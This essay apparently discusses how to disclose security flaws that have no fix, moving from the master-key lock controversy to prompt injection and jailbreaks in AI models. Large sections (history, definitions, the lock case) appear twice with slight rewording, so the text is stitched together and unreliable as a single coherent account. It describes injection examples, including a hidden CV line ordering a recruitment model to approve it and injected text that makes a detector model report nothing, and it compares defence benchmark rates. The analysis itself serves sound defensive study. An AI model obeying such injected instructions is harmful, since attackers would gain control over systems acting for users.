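# Disclosing Security Flaws That Have No Ready Fix: What to Publish, When, and Whom to Tell

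## How security flaws are normally reported, and which findings do not fit

Vulnerability disclosure means telling people about a weakness in a product or system so that they can repair it or protect themselves. The finder is often an outside researcher who cannot change the product and has to decide whom to tell, how much to say and when. Software companies and researchers have developed a routine for most of these decisions, but it depends on a repair being available. Some weaknesses have no repair, or have one that will not reach the people at risk for years.

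A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone can use to cause harm. One common kind is the buffer overflow, in which a program accepts more data than it has set aside room for, and the excess spills into memory it should not touch. A patch is a change that removes a vulnerability, such as a new version of the program that checks the length of the data first. A mitigation makes an attack harder, rarer or less harmful but leaves the weakness in place. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between people who find flaws and the companies that can fix them, offered a mitigation in 2004 for a flaw in the most popular web browser of the day. It advised people to use a different browser, which was controversial at the time, according to its *Why We Wrote This Guide*. The advice made people who followed it safer but did not fix the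 flaw.

An attack class is a general way of attacking that works on many systems and still works on the others after one is fixed. CERT/CC issued a notice about one that affects classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as pictures into categories. If developers train a classifier by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors, an attacker can craft inputs that it will misclassify. It was unclear whom CERT/CC should coordinate with, because the inventors of gradient descent had not deployed anything and nobody had a list of the products that relied on it. Prompt injection, in which an AI system mistakes text it reads for instructions, is another attack class.

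### How the usual rule came about

People argued about publishing the weak points of locks long before computers existed. In *Is it harmful to discuss security vulnerabilities?*, Matt Blaze, a computer scientist then at AT&T Labs, reprints an 1853 passage in which the lock inventor A. C. Hobbs called the fear of open discussion a fallacy, since rogues already knew more about their trade than anyone could teach them. Blaze contrasts this with a 1953 manual on opening safes, whose authors urged readers to destroy the book once they had become proficient.

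The first institution for handling information about security flaws in computing was founded in response to the Morris worm, a self-copying program by a Cornell graduate student. The worm began spreading through the networks that preceded today's internet on 2 November 1988. It used four vulnerabilities, including a buffer overflow, and clogged the network so badly that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Two scientists at DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, led the response and then recommended a permanent team. The Computer Emergency Response Team opened at Carnegie Mellon on 14 November. DARPA (1988) announced a month later that the team would identify and repair vulnerabilities as well as respond to emergencies. William Scherlis, one of the two scientists, later said the founders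 wanted a venue where institutions could safely share information they might not want to make public.

Advocates of secrecy wanted the finder of a flaw to tell only the vendor, meaning the company or project able to change the product. Advocates of full disclosure wanted every detail published at once, largely because they did not trust vendors to act otherwise. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2003) argued in *Locks and Full Disclosure* that vendors did not spend time and money fixing flaws until researchers routinely published them.

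Full disclosure could also help attackers. David Litchfield, co-founder of a British security firm, included working attack code in a bulletin about a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database, and whoever wrote the Slammer worm of early 2003 used that code as a template. Litchfield publicly asked whether publishing such code did more harm than good. *To Tell or Not to Tell* (Fisher, 2003) reports that hundreds of messages of support helped him decide to keep publishing sample attacks, on the reasoning that defenders would otherwise always be a step behind.

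Coordinated disclosure was the compromise. Versions of it appeared in a 2002 proposal by Christey and Wysopal, a 2004 framework from the US National Infrastructure Advisory Council, and later two international standards. Early supporters called it "responsible" disclosure, but the word was disputed. Vendors thought it irresponsible to publish a flaw without a patch, while finders said the same of vendors who took too long to produce one. CERT/CC and many other organisations therefore prefer "coordinated".

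*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), describes the ideal sequence. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, who checks it, acknowledges the report and estimates when a patch will be ready. The finder agrees to stay silent until that day, under what is called an embargo, and may test the patch in the meantime. The two sides exchange drafts of their public notices, and on the agreed date the vendor releases the patch and both publish. If the vendor stops answering, the finder may publish alone, though CERT/CC recommends sending the vendor a draft first. People still disagree about how long the finder should wait, but few in traditional computing now dispute that the finder should tell the vendor and wait before publishing.

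### What the rule takes for granted

This order makes sense if someone can make a fix, the fix can reach users, and attackers do not learn of the flaw first.

Ordinary software often satisfies the first two. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch fully resolves the vulnerability, and that automatic updates deliver it to users. They add that a website's owner can fix the site for everyone at once.

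The assumption that attackers won't find the flaw first is shakier, even for software. Shevlane and Dafoe count the likelihood that attackers will find a flaw themselves as a reason to disclose it, since secrecy then hides little. But the same likelihood makes waiting risky. CERT/CC warns that if one person can find a vulnerability, somebody else can too, and that leaks become more likely as an embargo grows longer and includes more parties. It also treats evidence that attackers are using a flaw as a strong reason to publish sooner. An embargo therefore relies on the patch arriving before attackers find the flaw. If no patch is coming, the finder has no obvious date to stop waiting.

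Many findings fail at least one of these assumptions. Fixing a small networked device may require replacing it, and many such devices cannot receive updates securely. A decentralised system such as a blockchain may have no vendor to tell. Outside computing, Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of viruses that resist vaccination, where knowing how to make the virus does little to help people protect against it. They also consider 1960s research on uranium enrichment, where a centrifuge design would have helped a state build a bomb without helping its neighbour protect itself, for example with better bunkers.

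### The master-key lock case

Blaze's work on door locks, also one of Shevlane and Dafoe's examples, is unusually well documented because both sides argued in public. Offices, schools, dormitories and apartment blocks use master-key systems, in which each door has its own key and caretakers carry one key that opens them all. *Rights Amplification in Master-Keyed Mechanical Locks* (Blaze, 2003) applied the methods of code-breaking to these systems and showed that a person with one ordinary key, and access to the lock it opens, could work out the master key for the whole system. The attack took little skill, used cheap materials and left no trace.

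*Master Key Copying Revealed* (Schwartz, 2003), the New York Times report that brought the finding to public notice, describes how Marc Weber Tobias, a lock expert who advised police forces, tested the instructions on a 15-year-old, who made a working master key. However, Clyde Roberson of the lock-maker Medeco told Windle, in *Key Control Gains New Urgency*, an article for building managers, that the attacker needed some trade knowledge and that better locks made the job harder. One case does not settle the point, but it makes it difficult to believe that only professionals were a threat.

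After finishing his work on master-keyed locks in autumn 2002, Blaze first circulated it privately among lock specialists, police and security researchers. A draft leaked onto the internet, and AT&T then sent an alert to law enforcement agencies across the United States. In *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability*, a notice for the general public, Blaze (2003) explained that secrecy was no longer possible and that a wider warning would now do more good than harm. He told owners that there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of giving up master keying.

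What he could offer them was a choice of partial or expensive measures:

- Stop using master keys and keep the individual keys in a locked cabinet, which he thought safest in most cases.
- Install one of the few lock designs that resist the method. Not many manufacturers' customers bought these, and security experts told Schwartz that the best-known design had problems of its own.
- Use locks whose blank keys are hard to buy. Blaze warned that this might give only the appearance of protection, because other suppliers often sold the blanks. Manufacturers had more faith in it, particularly for patented keys.
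- Split the building into several master systems, so that a forged key opens one floor and not all of them.

The last two are mitigations. The Associated Locksmiths of America, the main trade association, gave similar advice and also recommended taking outside doors off the master system. Even cheap measures were hard to sell. Lloyd Seliber, who taught master keying for the lock company Schlage, told Schwartz that patented keys added only 1 to 2 percent to the cost of a door, but that builders were often told to choose the cheaper option.

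The locksmiths' reaction startled Blaze. *Keep it secret, stupid!* (Blaze, 2003) describes an inbox full of angry letters. Most called him a moron because everybody already knew the method, and also irresponsible because it was too dangerous to publish. A few added that it could not work. In a later social media thread, he recalled death threats and a trade magazine that invited prominent locksmiths to denounce him month after month.

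Much of the trade evidently knew of the weakness already. Seliber said that it had existed "for 150 years" and that he taught the technique in his own classes. Darlington (2003), in *Re: Master Key Copying Revealed*, wrote as a former locksmith that anyone who had taken the association's course on master keying would recognise it. How long the trade had known is less certain. Blaze's essay puts the industry's silence at over half a century, but Fisher quoted the same passage three weeks later as "over a century", and Schneier also wrote of more than a century. All of this is testimony, much of it second-hand. Schwartz found only passing mentions of the technique in trade journals, mostly as a way to replace a lost master key.

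Among the customers, Tobias said that security managers did not know about the method, and nobody in the dispute claimed that tenants did. But some people who might misuse it had already learned about it. Several acquaintances told Blaze that they had discovered part of it by accident at college while making a master key to their dormitory, and others found internet postings up to 15 years old that explained how to make master keys.

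So the case does not fit the usual assumptions. Resistant locks existed, and an owner fitting out a new building could buy them, but someone had to change the locks by hand on the millions of doors already in use. Some attackers also had a head start of decades.

### The dilemma

Someone who finds a flaw with no ready fix does harm whether they publish it or stay silent. Silence leaves the people at risk uninformed and puts no pressure on vendors. Publishing teaches the method to people who did not know it, and those it warns may be unable to act. For example, a tenant who reads about a flaw in the building's locks cannot replace them all.

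Blaze told Schwartz that there is no way of knowing whether the bad guys already have an attack, and that publishing it at least puts both sides on an equal footing. A warning can also be useful without a fix. Schneier argued that even if no better lock had existed, many customers might have given up master keying had they known how easily someone could forge the key. Blaze tells friends who live in master-keyed buildings to fit a lock with a single key and accept that someone may have to break the door in an emergency. Locksmiths had long kept the flaw secret. By Blaze's account, they neither repaired the locks nor warned buyers during that time, and resistant designs disappeared from the market because customers had no reason to ask for them.

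The locksmiths had a better argument than their letters suggest. A few thieves and students may already know a method, but publication reveals it to the far larger number of people who hold a key and would never work it out for themselves. The defender has to change every lock, because an attacker needs only one. Blaze summarised the trade's position as being that the repair would be so painful and expensive that everyone was better off if the flaw stayed quiet. He said he saw the point, but he rejected it. CERT/CC, which exists to get warnings out, also cautions that announcing a problem without a specific remedy can give attackers the advantage until one arrives. Shevlane and Dafoe make a related objection, that letting users decide for themselves does not empower them when they have no good option. A public alarm may also direct attention to the wrong danger. Seliber thought that an insider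 who copied the master key was a far greater worry for most owners, and Len Sassaman (2003), in a mailing-list exchange about Blaze's paper, reported a prevailing view in physical security that users are not the best judges of the threats they face.

For locks, the argument for publication seems to me the stronger, though on grounds that do not carry over automatically.

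## How security flaws are normally reported, and which findings do not fit

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling others about a weakness in a product or system so that they can repair it or protect themselves from it. The finder is often an outside researcher who cannot change the product and has to decide whom to tell, how much to say and when. Software companies and researchers have turned most of this into a routine, but it depends on a repair being available. Some weaknesses have no repair, or have one that will take years to reach the people at risk.

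A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone can use to cause harm. One common kind is the buffer overflow, in which a program accepts more data than it has set aside room for, and the excess spills into memory it should not touch. A patch removes the vulnerability, in this case by making the program check the length of the data first. A mitigation makes an attack harder, rarer or less harmful but leaves the weakness in place. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body at Carnegie Mellon University, passes reports between the people who find flaws and the companies that can fix them. In 2004 it responded to a flaw in the most popular web browser by advising people to use a different one, a mitigation that was controversial at the time, according to its *Why We Wrote This Guide*. The advice made people who followed it safer but did not fix the flaw.

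An attack class is a general way of attacking that works on many systems and remains usable after any one of them is fixed. CERT/CC issued a notice about one that affects classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as pictures into categories. If developers train a classifier by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors, an attacker can craft inputs that it will put in the wrong category. It was unclear whom CERT/CC should coordinate with, because the inventors of gradient descent had not deployed anything and nobody had a list of the products that relied on it. Prompt injection, in which an AI system wrongly treats text it reads as instructions, is another attack class.

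### How the usual rule came about

People argued about publishing the weak points of locks long before computers existed. In *Is it harmful to discuss security vulnerabilities?*, Matt Blaze, a computer scientist then at AT&T Labs, reprints an 1853 passage in which the lock inventor A. C. Hobbs called the fear of open discussion a fallacy, since rogues already knew more about their trade than anyone could teach them. Blaze contrasts this with a 1953 manual on opening safes, whose authors urged readers to destroy the book once they were proficient.

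The Morris worm led to the founding of the Computer Emergency Response Team, the origin of CERT/CC. The worm, a self-copying program by a Cornell graduate student, began to spread on 2 November 1988 through the networks that preceded today's internet. It used four vulnerabilities, including a buffer overflow, and clogged the network so badly that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Two scientists at DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, led the response and then recommended a permanent team, which opened at Carnegie Mellon on 14 November. A month later, DARPA (1988) announced that the team would identify and repair vulnerabilities as well as respond to emergencies. William Scherlis, one of the two scientists, later said the founders wanted a place where institutions could safely share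 information that they might not want to make public.

People disagreed about what to tell the public about security flaws. Advocates of secrecy wanted the finder of a flaw to tell only the vendor, meaning the company or project able to change the product. Advocates of full disclosure wanted every detail published immediately, largely because they did not trust vendors to act otherwise. In *Locks and Full Disclosure*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2003) argued that before researchers routinely published flaws, vendors did not bother to spend time and money fixing them.

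Full disclosure also had drawbacks. David Litchfield, co-founder of a British security firm, included working attack code in a bulletin about a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database, and whoever wrote the Slammer worm of early 2003 used that code as a template. Litchfield publicly asked whether publishing such code did more harm than good. *To Tell or Not to Tell* (Fisher, 2003) reports that hundreds of messages of support helped him decide to keep publishing sample attacks. He reasoned that defenders would otherwise always be a step behind.

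Coordinated disclosure was the compromise. Versions of it appeared in a 2002 proposal by Christey and Wysopal, a 2004 framework from the US National Infrastructure Advisory Council, and later a pair of international standards. Early supporters called it "responsible" disclosure, but vendors thought it was irresponsible to publish without a patch, while finders thought the same of vendors who took too long to produce one. CERT/CC and many other organisations therefore prefer "coordinated".

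*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), describes the ideal sequence. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, who checks it, acknowledges the report and estimates when a patch will be ready. The finder agrees to an embargo, keeping the flaw private until that date, and may test the patch in the meantime. They share drafts of their public notices, and on the agreed date the vendor releases the patch and both publish. If the vendor stops answering, the finder may publish alone, though CERT/CC recommends sending the vendor a draft first. People still disagree about how long the finder should wait, but most vendors and researchers in traditional computing agree that the finder should tell the vendor and wait before publishing.

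### What the rule takes for granted

This order makes sense if someone can make a fix, the fix can reach users, and attackers do not learn of the flaw first.

Ordinary software often satisfies the first two. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch fully resolves the vulnerability, and that automatic updates deliver it to users. They add that a website's owner can fix the site for everyone at once.

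The assumption about attackers is shakier, even for software. Shevlane and Dafoe count the likelihood that attackers will find a flaw themselves as a reason to disclose it, since secrecy then hides little. But that likelihood also makes waiting for a patch risky. CERT/CC advises that if one person can find a vulnerability, somebody else can too, and that leaks become more likely as an embargo grows longer and includes more parties. It also considers evidence that attackers are using a flaw a strong reason to publish sooner. An embargo therefore relies on the patch arriving before the attackers do. If no patch is on the way, the finder has no obvious date to stop waiting.

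Many findings break at least one of the assumptions behind normal reporting. Fixing a small networked device may mean replacing it, and manufacturers often provide no secure way to update one automatically. A decentralised system such as a blockchain may have no vendor to tell. Outside computing, Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of vaccine-resistant viruses, where knowing how to make the pathogen does little to help people protect against it. They also consider uranium enrichment research in the 1960s, when a centrifuge design would have helped a state build a bomb but would not have helped other states build better bunkers.

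### The master-key lock case

The debate over Blaze's work on door locks, another of Shevlane and Dafoe's examples, is unusually well documented because both sides argued in public. Offices, schools, dormitories and apartment blocks use master-keyed systems, in which each door has its own key and caretakers carry one key that opens every door. *Rights Amplification in Master-Keyed Mechanical Locks* (Blaze, 2003) applied the methods of code-breaking to these systems and showed that a person with one ordinary key, and access to the lock it opens, could work out the master key for the whole system. The method took little skill and cheap materials, and left no trace.

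*Master Key Copying Revealed* (Schwartz, 2003), the New York Times report that brought the finding to public notice, describes a test of the instructions by Marc Weber Tobias, a lock expert who advised police forces. He gave them to a 15-year-old, who made a working master key. Clyde Roberson of the lock-maker Medeco doubted that it was so easy. He told Windle, in *Key Control Gains New Urgency*, an article for building managers, that the attacker needed some trade knowledge and that better locks made the job harder. One teenager's success does not settle the point, but it makes it hard to believe that only professionals were a threat.

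After finishing the work in autumn 2002, Blaze first circulated it privately among lock specialists, police and security researchers, but a draft leaked onto the internet. In January 2003 AT&T alerted law enforcement agencies across the United States. In *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability*, a notice for the general public, Blaze (2003) explained that secrecy was no longer possible and that a wider warning would now do more good than harm. He told owners that there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of giving up master keying.

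What he could offer them was a choice of partial or expensive measures:

- Stop using master keys and keep the individual keys in a locked cabinet, which he thought safest in most cases.
- Install one of the few lock designs that resist the method, such as the master ring. Few customers bought these, and security experts told Schwartz that the master ring had problems of its own.
- Use locks whose blank keys are hard to buy. Blaze warned that this might give only the appearance of protection, because other suppliers often sold the blanks. Manufacturers had more faith in it, particularly for patented keys.
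- Split the building into several master systems, so that a forged key opens one floor and not all of them.

The last two are mitigations. The Associated Locksmiths of America, the main trade association, gave similar advice and also advised owners to take outside doors off the master system. Even cheap measures were hard to sell. Lloyd Seliber, who taught master keying for the lock company Schlage, told Schwartz that patented keys added only 1 to 2 percent to the cost of a door, but that builders often had instructions to choose the cheaper option anyway.

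The locksmiths' reaction startled Blaze. *Keep it secret, stupid!* (Blaze, 2003) describes an inbox full of angry letters, most of which called him a moron, because everybody already knew the method, and irresponsible, because it was too dangerous to publish. A few added that it could not work. In a later social media thread, Blaze recalled death threats and a trade magazine that invited prominent locksmiths to denounce him month after month.

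Much of the trade evidently knew about the weakness already. Seliber said that it had existed "for 150 years" and that he taught the technique in his own classes. Darlington (2003), in *Re: Master Key Copying Revealed*, wrote as a former locksmith that anyone who had taken the association's course on master keying would recognise it. How long the trade had known is less certain. Blaze wrote in his essay that the industry had kept quiet for over half a century, but when Fisher quoted the same passage three weeks later, it read "over a century". Blaze has since put the age of master keying itself at about a century, which would rule out Seliber's figure. All of this is testimony, much of it second-hand. In print, Schwartz found only passing mentions of the technique in trade journals, usually as a way to replace a lost master key.

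As for the customers, Tobias said that security managers did not know about the method, and Blaze saw no sign that ordinary users of the locks did. But it had reached some people who could misuse it. Several acquaintances told Blaze that they had stumbled on part of it at college while making a master key to their dormitory, and others found internet postings up to 15 years old that explained how to make master keys.

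The case does not fit the usual assumptions. Resistant locks existed, and an owner fitting out a new building could buy them, but someone had to change each existing lock by hand. Some attackers also had a head start of decades.

### The dilemma

Someone who finds a flaw with no ready fix may cause harm whether or not they publish it. If they stay silent, the people at risk remain uninformed and vendors face no pressure to act. If they publish, they teach the method to people who did not have it, and the people they warn may be unable to act. A tenant who reads about a flaw in the building's locks, for example, cannot replace them all.

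Blaze argued for publishing by telling Schwartz that no one can know whether the bad guys already have an attack, and that publication at least puts both sides on an equal footing. A warning can also be useful without a patch. Schneier argued that even if no better lock had existed, many customers might have given up master keying had they known how easily someone could forge the key. Blaze tells friends who live in master-keyed buildings to fit a lock with a single key and accept that someone may have to break the door in an emergency. Locksmiths had already tried secrecy for a long time. By Blaze's account, they neither repaired the locks nor warned buyers during that time, and the resistant designs faded from the market while customers had no reason to ask for them.

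The locksmiths had a better argument than their letters suggest. A few thieves and students may know a method, but publication teaches it to the many more key holders who would never have worked it out. The defender has to change every lock, because an attacker needs only one. In Blaze's summary, the trade believed the repair would be so painful and expensive that everyone was better off keeping quiet. He saw the point but rejected it. Even CERT/CC, whose business is disclosure, cautions that announcing a problem without a specific remedy can give attackers the advantage until one arrives. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly object that letting users decide for themselves does not empower them when they have no good option. A public alarm may also direct attention to the wrong danger. Seliber thought an insider copying the master key was a far greater worry for most owners, and Len Sassaman (2003),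 in a mailing-list exchange about Blaze's paper, reported a prevailing view in physical security that users are not the best judges of the threats they face.

For locks, the case for publication is stronger than the case for silence, but for reasons that may not apply elsewhere. The draft had leaked, some attackers knew the method, and owners who could not repair their locks could still stop relying on them. The locksmiths' argument for silence would be much stronger than it was in 2003 if nobody else had found the flaw and people could not stop using what it affected. Even then, silence is easiest to defend while somebody is using the time to build a defence, and by Blaze's account the lock trade was not doing so.

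## Establishing whether the flaw can be fixed

The finder of a flaw needs to know early whether anyone can build a defence against it, because keeping the flaw secret is easiest to justify while someone is building one. "No ready fix" may mean that the vendor just needs longer than usual, or that the weakness will last as long as the product does.

### Sorting the finding

One question is whether the flaw is a single mistake or an example of an attack class. Security specialists list the two separately. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list assigns a number to each flaw in a particular product, while the Common Weakness Enumeration catalogues the types of mistake behind such flaws. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same division for AI systems. When nobody can patch a flaw, it would be recorded as a class, and each working attack on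 it would count as a separate vulnerability. This is useful because a developer can often block one attack without knowing how to remove the whole class.

The finder also has to ask whether anyone can remove the weakness or only make it harder to exploit. Nobody can yet remove the weakness that lets crafted pictures fool image classifiers, and Sinha and colleagues see little progress on it after more than a decade of research. Traditional computing has such cases too, including Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors. For these flaws, they write, the industry patches known exploits where it can, makes attacks require more resources, and layers other defences around the weak part.

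A repair also needs somebody who can apply it for everyone. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other how to route internet traffic, is insecure by design but too entrenched for anyone to replace. By contrast, a developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can change it for all users at once. If the developer has released the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone may hold a copy, and the developer cannot repair those copies. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse, may therefore remain in downloaded copies permanently even if the developer fixes it in the hosted model.

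Even if nobody can fix the flaw, somebody may be able to detect attacks and intervene. That may be enough if the harm builds up slowly. For example, an attacker might need weeks of help from a model, and the developer could close the account on the second day. It is not enough if a single successful attack does the damage. Owners of master-keyed buildings could not rely on detection, because Blaze's method left no trace.

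### Transluce's test

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counts a flaw as a security vulnerability only if it has a specific, feasible technical fix. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (August 2026), the flaw must also be reproducible, clearly defined, widely agreed to be undesirable, and something malicious actors could soon use to do concrete harm. Transluce generally tells the developer about such a flaw before it tells the public.

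Most of the problems Transluce finds in models fall into another category, behavioural flaws such as sycophancy (a tendency to flatter users or agree with them), manipulation and hate speech. For these it decides case by case whether to warn the developer first. It considers whether a specific fix exists or the flaw is an unsolved scientific problem, whether the developer is likely to act during a period of private notice, and whether secrecy would protect anyone in the meantime. Secrecy about a sycophantic model, for instance, may only stop people from choosing a better one, since attackers have little use for the information.

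Transluce makes an exception for a small minority of weaknesses in models' safeguards, which it treats as security vulnerabilities. These include universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide variety of harmful requests. Transluce makes the exception because these weaknesses are severe and far-reaching, and someone could use them to get help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It is less clear that a universal jailbreak meets Transluce's condition that a fix be feasible. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers. But blocking the reported jailbreak does not stop people from finding another. A universal jailbreak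 therefore fits Transluce's definition if the flaw is that particular jailbreak, but fits it badly if the flaw is the model's general susceptibility to jailbreaks. The exception seems right either way, because the developer can do something useful with the warning before the method becomes public.

In practice, finders often cannot apply this test alone. Outside evaluators cannot see how a developer trains and filters a closed model, so they have to guess whether a fix is feasible. The developer is more likely to know, but it has reasons to give whichever answer suits it.

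### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the best-documented AI flaw that has proved hard to fix. In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, was told to translate a text but instead followed an instruction in the text to write something else. The next day the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He explained that the flaw mattered outside a demonstration because developers were building products by joining their own instructions to text from strangers and sending the result to the model as a single string.

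Willison compared this to SQL injection, an old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. If a program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, the visitor can type SQL and the database will run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a gap for the visitor's text, which it sends separately. The database then treats that text only as a value, never as part of the command.

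Willison hoped for something similar for language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. One version of GPT-3 then turned out to have two such inputs already, and text in the data input could still override the instructions. Four days after his first post, Willison wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought the two-input solution "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the architecture language models used at the time.

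The difficulty arises because a language model receives its whole input as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and processes them all in the same way to predict the next token. A database engine executes commands and stores values by different means, so its designers can enforce a boundary between them. A developer can put labels around untrusted text in a language model's input, but the labels are tokens too, and the model has at best learned to respond to them most of the time.

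David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, set out this explanation in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In his example, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruitment system to approve it, and the model scoring the CV may treat the line as an instruction. He thought it very possible that such attacks "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. He compared the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a trusted program that an outsider manipulates into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considered language models inherently confusable. OpenAI admitted the same month that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

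This is a judgement about present designs, not a proof. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that prevention is impossible in the general case. A reader commented that the paper Schneier had linked was about jailbreaks, and that other architectures might avoid the problem. That correction seems fair, but a finder reporting a flaw this month has to deal with the models people use now.

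### How the defences have performed

Developers have tried training, filters and limits on what the system may do. Training teaches a model to put its developer's instructions ahead of anything in the data that looks like an instruction. Anthropic measured the effect on models that operate a web browser for a user, using an automated attacker that adapted its methods and had 100 attempts in each test environment. With no added safeguards, 13.8 percent of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0 percent against Claude Opus 4.5.

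Filters look for injected instructions and block them. In the same tests, Anthropic's older safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0 to 7.6 percent, while improved safeguards brought it down to 1.4 percent. Even a rate of about 1 percent is a meaningful risk, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Filters that look for known phrases do worse because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways, as David C points out. A second AI model can act as the filter, but it has the same weakness as the model it protects. In an example from Willison's first post, the injected text also told the detector to report that nothing had happened, and it did. More generally, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) points out that attackers have publicly broken some of the best defences for language models within hours of release.

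Willison (2025) rejects the common defence of filters that no security measure works every time. Parameterised queries, he points out, always prevent SQL injection when the programmer applies them correctly, and a programmer who makes a mistake can fix it and be fully protected again. If that protection were only 99 percent effective, he argues, nothing that relied on a database protected this way would be safe.

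His argument is stronger when attackers can keep trying. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, reported by The Decoder, a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of cases, ten attempts in 33.6 percent and a hundred in 63 percent. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, a hundred attempts would succeed about 99 percent of the time. The lower measured figure suggests that some targets are much harder than others, but a 63 percent success rate still means poor protection against a patient attacker.

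Restricting what the system may do limits the damage from injections that succeed. David C recommends safeguards that do not depend on the model's judgement. He cites a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model reading material from some party should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, an assistant that reads emails from strangers would have no access to tools that a stranger should not control.

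Tests of Claude Opus 4.6 show that the setting matters. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attack attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model worked through a graphical interface, attackers had succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6 percent of cases, or 57.1 percent with additional safeguards. The comparison shows that one model can be safe enough for one job and not for another, but it does not isolate the effect of restricting privileges, because the two settings differ in other ways.

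Restricting an assistant's tools limits what it can do. The thousands of companies that build products on these models also have to apply the restrictions themselves, since the model's developer cannot do it for them. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

By mid-2026 the best models had improved a great deal. Schneier reported the following results from a Gray Swan benchmark, which measured how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts:

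| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2 percent of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, about 15 times as often.

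However, the ranking depends on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 3.77 percent of the time against Sol, 3.32 percent against Terra and 2.94 percent against Luna. Luna was therefore the most robust of the three, although it was the least robust in Gray Swan's test. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded against Sol only about 0.05 percent of the time, but that is little evidence about the harder case of an agent reading other people's documents. Developers also choose which results to publish. In May 2026, by VentureBeat's count, Anthropic reported how attack success grew with repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

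Anthropic reports that no web browsing attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. About 31 percent of browser attacks succeeded against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, with the safeguards off, so some of the improvement may come from safeguards rather than the model. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2 percent. Attackers also do not choose attacks at random, but look for ones that work.

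Nobody can remove prompt injection as a class of attack from current models, although some products now resist it well. A vendor may still be able to fix an injection against one product completely, for example by removing the tool that made the attack harmful. Expecting the whole class to go away would be a mistake. David C warns buyers to be wary of any product whose seller claims it can stop prompt injection, and points out that even SQL injection, which had a cure, took a decade of breaches before better defaults made it rare.

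### When people call a fixable flaw inherent

The people deciding what to do about a flaw may wrongly think it is hard to fix. Google's treatment of jailbreaks is a useful case because the company has explained its reasons over several years. Google pays outside researchers for reports of security flaws, and its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, where a loophole "requires a fix", from an abuse risk, which is "often inherent to product features" and needs protection against large-scale misuse.

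When Google (2023) extended its bug bounties to generative AI, it included prompt injections that are invisible to the victim and change the victim's account, but excluded jailbreaks that affect only the user's own session. A year later, Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gave three reasons for excluding these jailbreaks. Their effect on other users was hard to assess. Google pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it was hard to tell whether two jailbreaks were the same. Finally, any model might have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fully mitigating them "may be completely infeasible".

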